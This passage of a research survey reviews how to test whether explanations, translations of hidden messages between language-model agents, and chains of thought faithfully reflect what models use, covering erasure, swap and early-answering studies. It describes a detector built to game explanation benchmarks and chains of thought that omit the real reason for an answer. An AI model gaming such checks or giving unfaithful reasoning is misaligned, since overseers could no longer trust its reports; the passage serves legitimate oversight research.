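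Newer language models have the same problem. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven of them, with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of tokens. They either deleted the unselected tokens or replaced them with tokens from other examples. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention-based explanations beat 86.4% of the random selections with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the result met their threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating any gap as a measure of uncertainty.

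### Removing only a little at a time

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine extra training with smaller deletions. They fine-tune a copy of the model (train it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing. Since no explanation method chooses the gaps, their pattern cannot reveal the answer as it can in ROAR, and the same copy can be used to test every method. During the evaluation, they never delete more than the copy has learned to handle.

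Suppose an input has 100 tokens, an explanation marks 40 of them, and the copy has trained on inputs with up to 10 tokens missing. An ordinary comprehensiveness test would delete all 40 marked tokens. F-Fidelity deletes a random 10 of the 40, records whether the answer changes, and repeats this with other random choices. A matching test deletes a few unmarked tokens, which should make little difference if the explanation is good.

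Zheng and colleagues checked the scores by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that they knew the right ranking in advance. For a score based on deleting the important parts, a correlation of −1 would mean it recovered that ranking perfectly. In one test, with small photographs and an explanation method called Grad-CAM, F-Fidelity reached −0.60. Ordinary deletion got 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both tended to rank noisier explanations above cleaner ones.

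For text, however, ordinary deletion recovered the ranking almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to missing words and that simpler tests are often good enough for them. Hase and colleagues measured something different, so the two teams' results don't necessarily conflict. A test can correctly rank explanations by how much noise they contain even if strange inputs distort every individual score. A correct ranking might be enough for someone comparing translators across thousands of messages, but an overseer deciding whether to trust one translation needs that translation's score to be reliable.

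### Better scores from the same explanations

If a model behaves differently on erased inputs, a developer can exploit the difference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a system that does this. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

Their system adds a detector to an ordinary classifier. The detector is trained to tell apart complete inputs, inputs containing only the explanation, and inputs missing the explanation. For a complete input, the system returns the classifier's usual answer. If only the explanation is present, the system reports full confidence in the original answer, which gives the best possible sufficiency. If the explanation is missing, it reports zero confidence in that answer, which gives the best possible comprehensiveness.

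Suppose a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and still 0.4 confident after the experimenter deletes the marked words. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the detector, the confidence after deletion falls to 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, although the classifier and the marked words have not changed.

On ERASER's film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing accuracy on ordinary reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick. The detector made some mistakes, which slightly changed the classifier's normal predictions on some other datasets.

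Hsia and colleagues argue that this matters even if nobody would build such a system in good faith, because a benchmark is meant to encourage people to optimise for it, so a good one should reward only real improvements. They also gamed EVAL-X, a set of metrics that avoids unfamiliar inputs by scoring explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked text. They took the classifier's answer and marked the words in the review that most often accompany that answer in the training data. Ten such words were enough to pass, although they were chosen using nothing about the classifier except its answer. Familiar inputs therefore do not by themselves make a score trustworthy.

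A receiver's score could be inflated unintentionally. Many programs check incoming data and stop if it is malformed. Suppose the receiver in the three-door example stops whenever part of a message is blank. The probability that it picks door B then falls from 0.90 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90, the highest possible value in this example. The score would be the same whichever part the experimenter blanked.

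Language models can behave like this too. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that unnatural text can trigger refusals. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a model keeps answering from its own knowledge after the relevant words are removed. If the receiver could guess the scout's plan, a faithful translation would look unimportant.

### Erased messages and the receivers that read them

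A receiver trained only on complete messages has not learned how to respond to a block of zeros in the middle of one. Two receivers trained with different seeds might both pick door B with probability 0.90 when they get the scout's message. If the experimenter then blanks the message, and the first receiver picks B with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.70, comprehensiveness is 0.80 for the first and 0.20 for the second, even though the message and its translation are the same for both.

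It is also unclear what a neutral replacement would be. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) note that tests that replace words with a padding token or a random token favour explanations that mark words very different from the replacement. If the same holds for hidden messages, setting positions to zero would exaggerate the importance of positions with large numbers.

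Some developers already train receivers to cope with missing messages. In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) trained groups of agents on tasks such as pursuit and navigation. To speed up learning and make the agents robust to broken connections, they randomly replaced whole messages from other agents with zeros during training, but always left each agent its own observations. As a side effect, a zeroed message becomes a familiar input, much as in the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues.

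Other work supports the benefit for robustness. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), agents trained with 25% of messages zeroed coped substantially better with lost messages than agents trained without losses. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents did worse when little communication got through, and that randomly dropping communication during training greatly helped.

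However, a blank message may be familiar to the receiver without being neutral. The 2020 paper suggests that a receiver without a message may have learned to keep moving towards its current target, which works most of the time. Erasing a "keep going" message would then change nothing, and the message would look useless even if the receiver normally acts on it. These methods also remove whole messages. They make it reasonable to test whether a receiver depends on a message at all, but a message missing the content of one sentence is still unfamiliar to the receiver.

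A retrained receiver may use different parts of the message from the original, so its score may not apply to the agent that people want to oversee. If the sender keeps learning during the retraining, the code may change too. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) had a sender describe coloured shapes with two invented symbols so that a receiver could pick the right one. In one version, they replaced the receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 rounds, and in the other they kept the same receiver. The pairs succeeded about 97% of the time in both versions, but a measure of how consistently similar objects get similar messages rose to 0.59 with replacements and fell to 0.51 without them.

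A translator that had learned the old code could therefore be wrong about the new one, even though the agents performed as well as before. Li and Bowling's replacements were drastic, and a little fine-tuning would probably change a code less. Experimenters can avoid the problem by freezing the sender while they retrain the receiver, but the retrained receiver will still differ from the original.

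### Remedies for a deployed agent

ROAR is the least practical remedy. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, which would be extremely expensive for a large language model. ROAR also measures what a new receiver could learn from the remaining message, rather than what the deployed receiver uses. A narrower use could be to train a small model on the untranslated parts of many messages and test whether it can predict, for example, whether the scout wants the camera off. If it can, the translations are leaving out something the sender encoded, even if the current receiver ignores it.

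Training on erased inputs is the best remedy if the developer does it before deployment, because people then test the same agent that runs. The loss of 0.7 points is small, although Hase and colleagues measured it on text classifiers, and the loss for a large agent could be different. The developer would have to erase parts of messages as well as whole ones.

Applying the same training after deployment produces a modified copy of the model. Amara and colleagues say that fine-tuning makes their method suitable for models that outsiders can reach only through an API, which lets them send inputs and receive outputs. But the provider would have to allow fine-tuning, and the result would still be a copy. Basu and Chakraborty make the same objection to F-Fidelity, which shows whether an explanation would be faithful for a model that had learned to handle altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs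 to know about the model in use. Checking that the copy and the original agree on ordinary messages would not show that they agree on erased ones, since the system that Hsia and colleagues built agreed with the original classifier on ordinary reviews but behaved completely differently on erased ones.

The other half of F-Fidelity, limited random removal, needs no change to the agent. Zheng and colleagues compared the full method with an earlier one that uses small deletions without fine-tuning. On the difficult Grad-CAM test, the earlier method scored 0.20, much better than ordinary deletion but much worse than the full method's −0.60. In the other three image comparisons with the same type of network, both methods recovered the right ranking perfectly. Small deletions therefore seem to provide much of the benefit, though not reliably.

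Deletion tests are less suited to hidden messages, because neighbouring positions may still carry a deleted fact. The receiver could then behave as before even if the fact was essential, so a small drop would prove very little. A large drop after a small deletion would be informative, provided that deleting the same number of random positions had much less effect.

For an agent that can't be retrained, the most defensible erasure test would combine small deletions, random controls, and at least two ways of removing content. One of these ways should use material from real messages, which is closer to what the receiver normally reads. Delivering a swapped message is the fullest version of this approach. If the methods disagree as badly as they did for Llama-3.2, the auditor should report the test as inconclusive.

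## Erasing and swapping hidden messages between language-model agents

In 2026, three teams erased or swapped hidden messages to test whether agents that exchange internal numbers communicate at all. They did not test translations. But judging a translation by the receiver's behaviour can only work if the receiver responds to the message's content, and these studies show how often it does.

### Signalling and listening

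The idea behind all three studies comes from research on invented codes. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguished signalling, where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from listening, where the message changes what the receiver does.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can send informative signals even when the agents receiving them mostly ignore them. They trained pairs of agents on simple games. In each round, both agents choose an action, and a randomly drawn table of payoffs determines what each one gets. The agents could exchange symbols before acting. In the smallest games, an agent's symbol helped to predict its next action, with a score of 0.20 on a measure that is zero when two things are unrelated. But in 89% of test games, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent. When the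 team replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery, throughout training, the score was still 0.20.

The agents had learned to signal by accident, because each one computed its symbol and its action from the same internal layers, which made the two correlated. When the team gave the agents separate networks for symbols and actions, the score fell to 0.03.

A translator could correctly have read one of these symbols as "I am about to take the first action", and an overseer might find that translation useful. But no experiment on the receiver could have confirmed it, because the receiver ignored the symbols.

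Lowe and colleagues also warned that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages contain nothing useful. They recommended measuring how the receiver responds to different possible messages instead.

### A registry that only the sender sees

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, applied this advice to LatentMAS, the system in which one agent hands its key-value cache to the next. They kept the receiver's task the same and compared its accuracy under several conditions:

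- True message: the cache that the sender produced for this question.
- Swapped message: the cache that the sender produced for another question in the same batch.
- Zeroed message: a cache of the same size, filled with zeros.
- Random message: random numbers with the same average and spread as the true message.
- Irrelevant message: the cache that the sender produces after reading a similar text that cannot answer the question.
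- Direct text: the sender's private information, copied word for word into the receiver's prompt.

Every swapped message is the true message for some other question, so the receiver gets the same set of messages in both conditions, and only their pairing with questions differs. A drop in accuracy therefore cannot be caused by malformed messages.

The team needed a task that the receiver could not solve alone, so they generated four-line registries that matched made-up names with made-up signal words, with lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The sender read the registry, while the receiver saw only a question that named one of the signal words and asked which of four made-up names went with it. No model could have learned the answers in training because the words were new each time. With four names to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

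With Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it got the true message. With the irrelevant message, it got 23.4 to 25.2% right. The gap was also large for the four other models the team tested, which came from three model families in all. It was even larger when the team rewrote the registries as short prose paragraphs.

The message's useful content therefore raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 76 percentage points, from 24% to 100%. Accuracy was 11% with swapped messages and 2% with zeroed ones, both well below guessing, so using these controls as the baseline would give larger estimates of 89 and 98 points.

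The receiver did worse than guessing with swapped messages because it followed them. About 64% of its answers matched the correct letter for the question the message came from, against 21 to 23% with irrelevant messages. Zeroed messages seem to have disrupted the receiver more generally. In the prose version, only about a quarter of its replies to zeroed messages contained a readable answer, and the team counted the rest as wrong.

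The irrelevant message is the fairest of these controls for the registry, but it is not always neutral. In the prose version, it also left most replies without a readable answer, and accuracy fell to 4–6%. Anyone who uses such a control should check that the receiver still answers in the usual format.

### Receivers that can manage alone

Most published claims for hidden messages rest on standard benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question and could answer it without help. Cheng and colleagues ran the same comparisons on GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MedQA (medical exam questions), with 500 questions and five runs per condition. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of these experiments, with the registry for comparison.

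| Condition | Registry, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | MedQA, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True message | 100.0 | 93.7 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Swapped message | 11.1 | 93.7 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
| Zeroed message | 1.8 | 93.0 | 60.5 | 1.1 |
| Random message | not tested | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| No message | not tested | 93.0 | 64.2 | not tested |

On the benchmarks, swapping made almost no difference. A small difference can mean that an experiment is too weak to detect a larger one, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference above a chosen limit. They chose 2.8 points because the LatentMAS paper reports an average gain of 2.8% over agents that communicate in text. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed. The largest difference was 1.52 points in favour of the true message, for the smallest model on GSM8K.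 The two tests with Mistral-Nemo also found no advantage for the true message, but the results varied too much from run to run to establish equivalence.

The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, so the models may have memorised some of them and needed the messages less. When the team repeated the GSM8K comparison on 500 official test questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.64 points lower with true messages than with swapped ones, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the original result.

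The receiver was certainly reading the cache, since replacing it with random numbers destroyed accuracy on every benchmark. But it did not matter which question the cache came from.

The MedQA results show most clearly how erasure can exaggerate the role of content. Zeroing the message cost 14.7 points. An overseer with a translation that described a patient's symptoms, and with this result, would reasonably conclude that the receiver relied on those symptoms. But a message about a different patient cost only 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from nothing. Cheng and colleagues also ran the receiver with no message at all, which allowed them to divide the 14.68 points into three parts:

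- 3.68 points were damage done by the zeros, because the receiver did better with no message than with a zeroed one.
- 10.60 points were the benefit of having any message of this kind, including one about the wrong patient.
- 0.40 points were the benefit of having the message for the right patient.

Part of the 10.60 points had to do with the format of the answers. Without a message, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 replies contained no readable answer, compared with 34 with the true message. The message apparently helped the receiver give a readable answer, regardless of what information about the patient the message contained.

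A hint about how to format an answer is also part of a message's content, and it may have helped the receiver most. If so, a translation could report the patient's symptoms perfectly and still leave out what the receiver used. Swapping in a message about another patient cannot reveal this omission, because that message contains the same hint.

The effect of zeroing also varied widely between models and tasks. With Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, zeroing the message raised accuracy by 7.5 points. With Mistral-Nemo on GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by 78.1 points, although swapping the message did not lower it. Deleting the message sent to the Mistral-Nemo receiver would make almost any translation look comprehensive.

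### Need is a condition for the test

The registry and the benchmarks differ in many ways besides the receiver's need for the message. To isolate that factor, Cheng and colleagues put the registry's text in the receiver's prompt as well. The receiver then answered every question correctly even with a swapped message, whereas the same swap had lowered accuracy by 89 points when the receiver could not see the registry. The team treats this as supporting evidence rather than proof, because accuracy was already at its maximum with the true message.

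An erasure test of a translation needs a receiver that does badly without the message. If the receiver can do the task alone, its score will depend little on whether the translation is correct. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with the true message and 93.0% with none, so a blank translation would rate almost as well on sufficiency as the true message.

A receiver may need the information in a message and still fail to get it. Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the registry task. In Cache-to-Cache, which converts one model's cache for use by another, the receiver got about 23% right with either true or swapped messages, although it got nearly everything right when it could read the registry as text. It got 6% right with zeroed messages, so someone using only an erasure test would have attributed a 17-point gain to the messages' content, even though the team could detect no transfer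 of content. KVComm, which passes on only some of the cache's layers, reached 32% with true messages and 23% with swapped ones. The team tested only one released or adapted configuration of each system, so other configurations might do better.

Before scoring a translation, it is useful to check that the receiver does well with the true message and poorly with an irrelevant one. Made-up facts make this easy to arrange, but Cheng and colleagues also mention a more realistic setting, in which agents at different hospitals keep their patient records private and exchange compact hidden messages about a diagnosis.

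### Small totals and large parts

Zhang and Emu carried out a similar study of LatentMAS, and their results show why the overall effect of a message is a poor guide to its content. They divided the overall effect into the effect of a swapped message compared with no message, plus the gain from replacing the swapped message with the true one. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, in percentage points:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

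Receiving a message of this kind lowered the receiver's accuracy, but the right content made up for most of the loss, so the total effect was close to zero. An experimenter who only compared accuracy with and without the message would have concluded that there was nothing worth translating.

For the larger Qwen3-8B, the result was +1.67 = +3.96 − 2.29, which would mean that the right message was worse than a swapped one. But this comes from only 60 questions with two runs each, and the Qwen3-4B result from 100 questions with three runs each. The same calculation with Cheng and colleagues' figures, from 500 questions and five runs, gives −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52 for Qwen3-4B and +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00 for Qwen3-8B. The opposing effects in the smaller model therefore look real, though probably weaker than Zhang and Emu found, and the reversal in the larger model looks like noise.

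Messages seem to have more room to help on harder questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15.00 points. Of that gain, 8.33 points remained with a swapped message, and 6.67 depended on the right content. Zhang and Emu ran this test once, on 60 problems, and the plausible range for the 6.67-point effect is 0.4 to 12.5 points. None of their GSM8K or MATH-500 results was precise enough to rule out a content effect larger than one point.

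They also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's message scored 5.17 points higher than a swapped one and 2.00 points lower than the receiver's own, though the 2.00-point difference could be due to chance. So the content mattered, but the receiver, or a translator that solved the task itself, could probably have supplied it.

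### How a wrong message misleads

Swapping avoids the main fault of erasure, because the receiver gets a message that a sender really produced. This matters a great deal for caches, because a model may be unable to read an altered cache even when it is very similar to a real one. In *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) removed the answer to a question from a passage, then added slight noise to the model's own cache of the edited passage. The noisy cache was 99.5% similar to the original by a standard measure, but the model's accuracy fell from 18% to 0.5%. A genuine cache of the full passage was about equally far from the original, and with it the model got 44.5% right. A re-encoder that produces nearly the right numbers may therefore still produce a cache that the model can't read.

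But a swapped message is not a neutral replacement either, and the clearest evidence is in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and revises it over many passes, instead of writing from left to right. The agents in this study exchanged four lists of 128 numbers each through a small trained adapter. In the lookup task, the sender and receiver each held some links in a chain of facts. In the code-table task, one agent knew which of ten entries it needed, and the other had the table. The third task used QASC, a set of science questions with eight possible answers each, and gave each agent one of the two facts that support the answer. The table below shows the receiver's accuracy in per cent.

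| Task | No message | True message | Swapped message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 |
| Code table | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| QASC | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

On QASC, the receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the true message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a swapped one. The experimenters report the 34.0-point difference between true and swapped messages as the effect of content, which is fair because only the content changed. However, the true message improved accuracy by only 8.2 points over no message, and the remaining 25.8 points are harm done by the wrong message.

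Two features of the study probably made the harm larger. The experimenters chose each swapped QASC message from a question with a different correct answer, so it consistently favored a wrong answer. They also trained the adapter to preserve the information that determines the answer and, for the lookup task, to produce different messages when the sender held different facts. Cheng and colleagues note that Interlat, the system from Du and colleagues, similarly trains its receiver to tell matching messages from mismatched ones. Interlat's swap test also takes the replacement from a different task, so the replacement may be unusual in other ways too. Training may therefore partly explain a receiver's sensitivity to swaps. Cheng and colleagues found much less sensitivity on standard benchmarks in LatentMAS, which has no such training.

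Swapping messages is a good way to test whether the receiver uses their specific content. To measure how much that content helps, an experimenter also needs to compare the results with those from no message and from an irrelevant message.

Replacing a single fact disrupts the receiver less than swapping the whole message, because the receiver still gets a normal message relevant to its question. In the lookup task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples after the replacement. It gave the answer implied by the new fact as often as it had answered correctly with ordinary messages, so its wrong answers were probably ordinary errors rather than confusion caused by the replacement.

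### From used content to a correct translation

The diffusion study concludes that researchers can test whether the vectors carry relevant content without translating them. Because the test involves no translation, a successful swap or replacement provides no evidence about any particular translation.

Noticing that a message has changed is easier than reporting what is in it, so checking that the translation changes with the message does not show that the translation is accurate. Wang and colleagues compared several small models that answer set questions about a cache. One of them, a simple attention-based reader, was good at recovering one private value but judged only 71.0% of individual facts correctly, compared with 99.5% for the team's main system. The simple reader still detected more substituted messages, 97.9% against 93.1%. A translator could likewise pick up one distinctive detail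 in each message, change its text when that detail changes, and be wrong about much of the rest.

The same study shows that a message can contain much more information than the receiver uses. Wang and colleagues' system recovered the sender's private values with 99.3% accuracy, but changing a private fact moved the receiver's probability for the relevant answer by only 13.8 points.

### When text works better than the message

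The direct-text condition seems to test a perfect translation, because the receiver gets the sender's information in plain words. With Mistral-Nemo, the receiver answered 84 to 86% of the registry questions correctly from the hidden message and nearly 100% from the text. With accuracy in place of confidence, sufficiency would be about 0.85 − 1.00 = −0.15.

Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as a contest between text and hidden messages, and say they never use it as a baseline for text communication. They included it to check that the receiver could do the task when it had the facts. The condition copies the text the sender read into the receiver's prompt, so it changes the form of the prompt as well as the information available. A sender that communicated in text would instead have to decide what to write, and could leave something out or make a mistake.

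For the same reason, the direct text is not a translation of the message. It reports what the sender knew, whether or not the message carried it. Even so, the result shows that a negative score need not mean a translation left out the sender's doubts. Here the score was negative because the receiver got the facts in a form it could use better.

The hidden message may have done worse either because it had lost some of the registry or because it contained the whole registry but the receiver failed to read some of it. In the first case, a translation that gave all four lines correctly would be unfaithful, since some of its information would have come from somewhere else. In the second, the same translation would be faithful to what the sender encoded but a poor guide to what the receiver did.

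Accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, but a small model trained to read specific facts from the cache, like that of Wang and colleagues, might. If it could recover the right pair of words from messages that led the receiver to a wrong answer, those messages contained the information. An overseer trying to predict the agents' behaviour would also want to see the errors. In about 15% of the Mistral-Nemo examples, the receiver answered incorrectly after reading the hidden message, while someone who read only a perfect account of the registry would have expected a correct answer.

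### Predicting the answer after a swap

An experimenter can combine swaps and translations in one test. The experimenter delivers a swapped message, records the receiver's new answer, and has the translator translate the message without seeing that answer. A predictor, either a person or another model, then reads the receiver's task and the translation and predicts the answer. If the translation reports the content that the receiver acts on, it should make the prediction more accurate.

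Let a′ be the answer that the receiver gives after the swapped message, t′ the translation of the swapped message, and t the translation of the original message. With P as the probability that the predictor assigns to an answer, the score could be:

P(a′ given t′) − P(a′ given t)

The second term controls for what the predictor could guess from the task and any fluent text about a similar subject. The experimenter should also report results separately for the examples where the swap changed the receiver's answer. If messages don't affect the receiver's answers, as was nearly the case on GSM8K, a translation has no effect to explain.

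In the three-door example, suppose the swapped message comes from a scout in another building and says that the guard has left door C. The receiver picks C. Given the translation "The guard has left door C", the predictor might assign C a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.05 given the translation of the original message about door B, so the score would be 0.85. A translator that always wrote about door B would score zero. But the false translation "Doors A and B are on fire, so take door C" would also score 0.85. The test can detect a translation that implies the wrong action, but it is no better than sufficiency at detecting one that gives a false reason for the right action.

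Even a perfect translation would not always allow a good prediction, because receivers can react oddly to mismatched messages. In the registry experiment, about a third of the answers after a swap did not match the letter for the other question. The experimenter could estimate the highest realistic score by giving the predictor the text the sender read before producing the swapped message. A translator that came close to this score would be doing about as well as anyone could expect.

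Replacing a single fact, such as the guard's position, would make the test stricter and expose the story about the fire. The rest of the translation should then stay much the same.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on messages between agents. Wang and colleagues swapped messages, but they compared the facts they read from the cache with the sender's public statement, not with the receiver's new answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test on single models. The researchers gave a predictor, the language model Opus 4.8, a transcript of another model's behaviour and a claim about what that model would do if part of its input were different. The predictor could use tools that describe the other model's internal states in English, including a natural language autoencoder, but it could not run that model on the altered input, which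 would have revealed the answer. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of a predictor that saw only the transcript.

They also point out that good predictions are not useful in themselves, because anyone with access to the model could run the experiment instead. The same is true of two agents in a laboratory. Researchers would run the test to learn how far to trust a translator on messages that nobody has time to check by experiment.

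## Cutting a chain of thought short, and cutting a message short

A chain of thought is a little like a message from a model to itself, because the model writes out its reasoning and then reads it back when it answers. The simplest test of whether the answer depends on this text is early answering, in which researchers cut the text short and ask for the answer at once. They can cut a message between agents in the same way, but this tests a translation only if the translator translates each shortened message afresh.

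### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four tests, each aimed at one way in which a chain of thought could be unfaithful:

- Early answering: the experimenters cut the chain after each sentence, starting with no chain at all, and ask for an answer each time. If the later sentences make no difference, the model probably wrote them when its answer was already certain, which the team calls post-hoc reasoning.
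- Adding mistakes: a language model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the tested model continues the chain from there. If the answer stays the same, the tested model may be ignoring what it wrote.
- Paraphrasing: a language model that has not seen the question rewords the beginning of the chain, and the tested model continues from the new wording. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
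- Filler tokens: a row of dots replaces the chain. If the dots improve accuracy, the model may be benefiting from the extra computation and not from the reasoning in the text.

The tested model had 175 billion parameters and was fine-tuned as an assistant. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the team collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

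The team summarised early answering in one number, the area over a curve. The curve shows how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain, plotted against how much of the chain it had. In an invented example, the answers match 40% of the time with no chain, 60% with one sentence, 80% with two and 100% with all three. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.70 under the curve and 0.30 over it, so the score is 0.30. A score of 0 means the chain never changed the answer. The table gives the scores for four of the eight tasks, with accuracy in per cent.

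| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, the model depended quite heavily on its chains, although they barely improved its accuracy. Paraphrasing made little difference on almost all tasks, and filler tokens never helped.

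Larger models seemed to depend less on their chains of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer confidently without the chain.

### Where the steps stop mattering in newer models

Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, now write chains of thousands of tokens. Researchers have repeated early answering on many of these models and usually find that the answer stops changing long before the chain ends. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the first quarter of the reasoning, and nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) interrupted Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens on about 3,500 problems. For half of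 the chains, the answer stopped changing within the first 36% of the thinking. Depending on the set of problems, 54% to 64% of all thinking tokens came after the answer had stopped changing.

The position varies greatly between models. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that raised a model's confidence the most. It came 13 to 23% of the way through the chain for a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The rise in confidence was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's chains, the biggest rise was typically 4.6 times the second biggest.

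The effect of cutting a chain of thought short also depends on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer from start to finish on 19% of questions with numerical answers, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 98% of tasks that required it to choose a software tool. If receivers behave the same way when they choose tools, many of their choices may be settled before a message arrives.

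Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the point much later. They describe a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85% of the chain, after which further steps contribute little. They tested three older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it, and finding the step where this lowered confidence most. That step is the most influential one, but it need not be where the answer stops changing. The horizon also varies more than the range suggests, since on one logic task it was the last step for two of the three models.

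The settling point is much easier to find afterwards than while the model is still reasoning. When Lorup stopped Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Datta and colleagues found that answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so they also report results that count a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

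Later steps can still affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written after its decisive sentence on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 72% of cases, compared with 27% when they altered numbers in the earlier part. The earlier part therefore matters far more, but errors in the later text, which the model could have done without, still changed more than a quarter of its answers.

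### Used text and truthful text

The main objection to all these tests is that they show whether a model uses the text, not whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a user hints that the answer is C. The model writes an argument for C that never mentions the hint, then relies on that argument when it answers. Cutting the argument short would change the answer, so the early answering test would give the chain a good score even though it leaves out the real reason. Lanham and colleagues accept this, saying that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

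There is some evidence that the two properties do not always go together in practice. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary chains with chains in which the model splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in turn. Inserting mistakes changed 28.7% of answers with the new chains, up from 9.6% with ordinary ones, and sensitivity to cutting rose slightly. By these tests, the new chains were more faithful, meaning that the model used its written reasoning more. But the model was also easier to mislead. When the prompt contained misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, accuracy fell by 16.0 points with the new chains and by 11.3 with ordinary ones.

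Tests that insert mistakes can also show where the answer is written rather than where the work is done. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of solutions to school mathematics problems and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line first. When a wrong final line followed correct reasoning, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters copied the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. A model with 32 billion did so in only about 1%, so this may matter little for the largest models.

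Low scores are ambiguous for a different reason. The 2023 model got 96% on ARC Easy without a chain of thought, so its score of 0.02 may mean only that it didn't need one. The chain could still correctly describe how someone, or even the model itself, would work out the answer.

One reply is to leave out questions the model can answer without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence. Answers in the remaining chains still settled well before the end, so the early settling in newer models is not just a result of easy questions. Garcia similarly recommends running the model on the question alone, and drawing conclusions only if the chain clearly improves accuracy. This rule is sensible but strict, and would probably exclude LogiQA, where chains added one point of accuracy but often changed the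 model's answer.

A better reply is to compare the model with a reader. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cut the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and forced the model to answer at each one. It also gave the same partial text to another language model, the reader, and asked what final answer the text indicated, if any. On MMLU, exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers and the reader's predictions improved at nearly the same rate.

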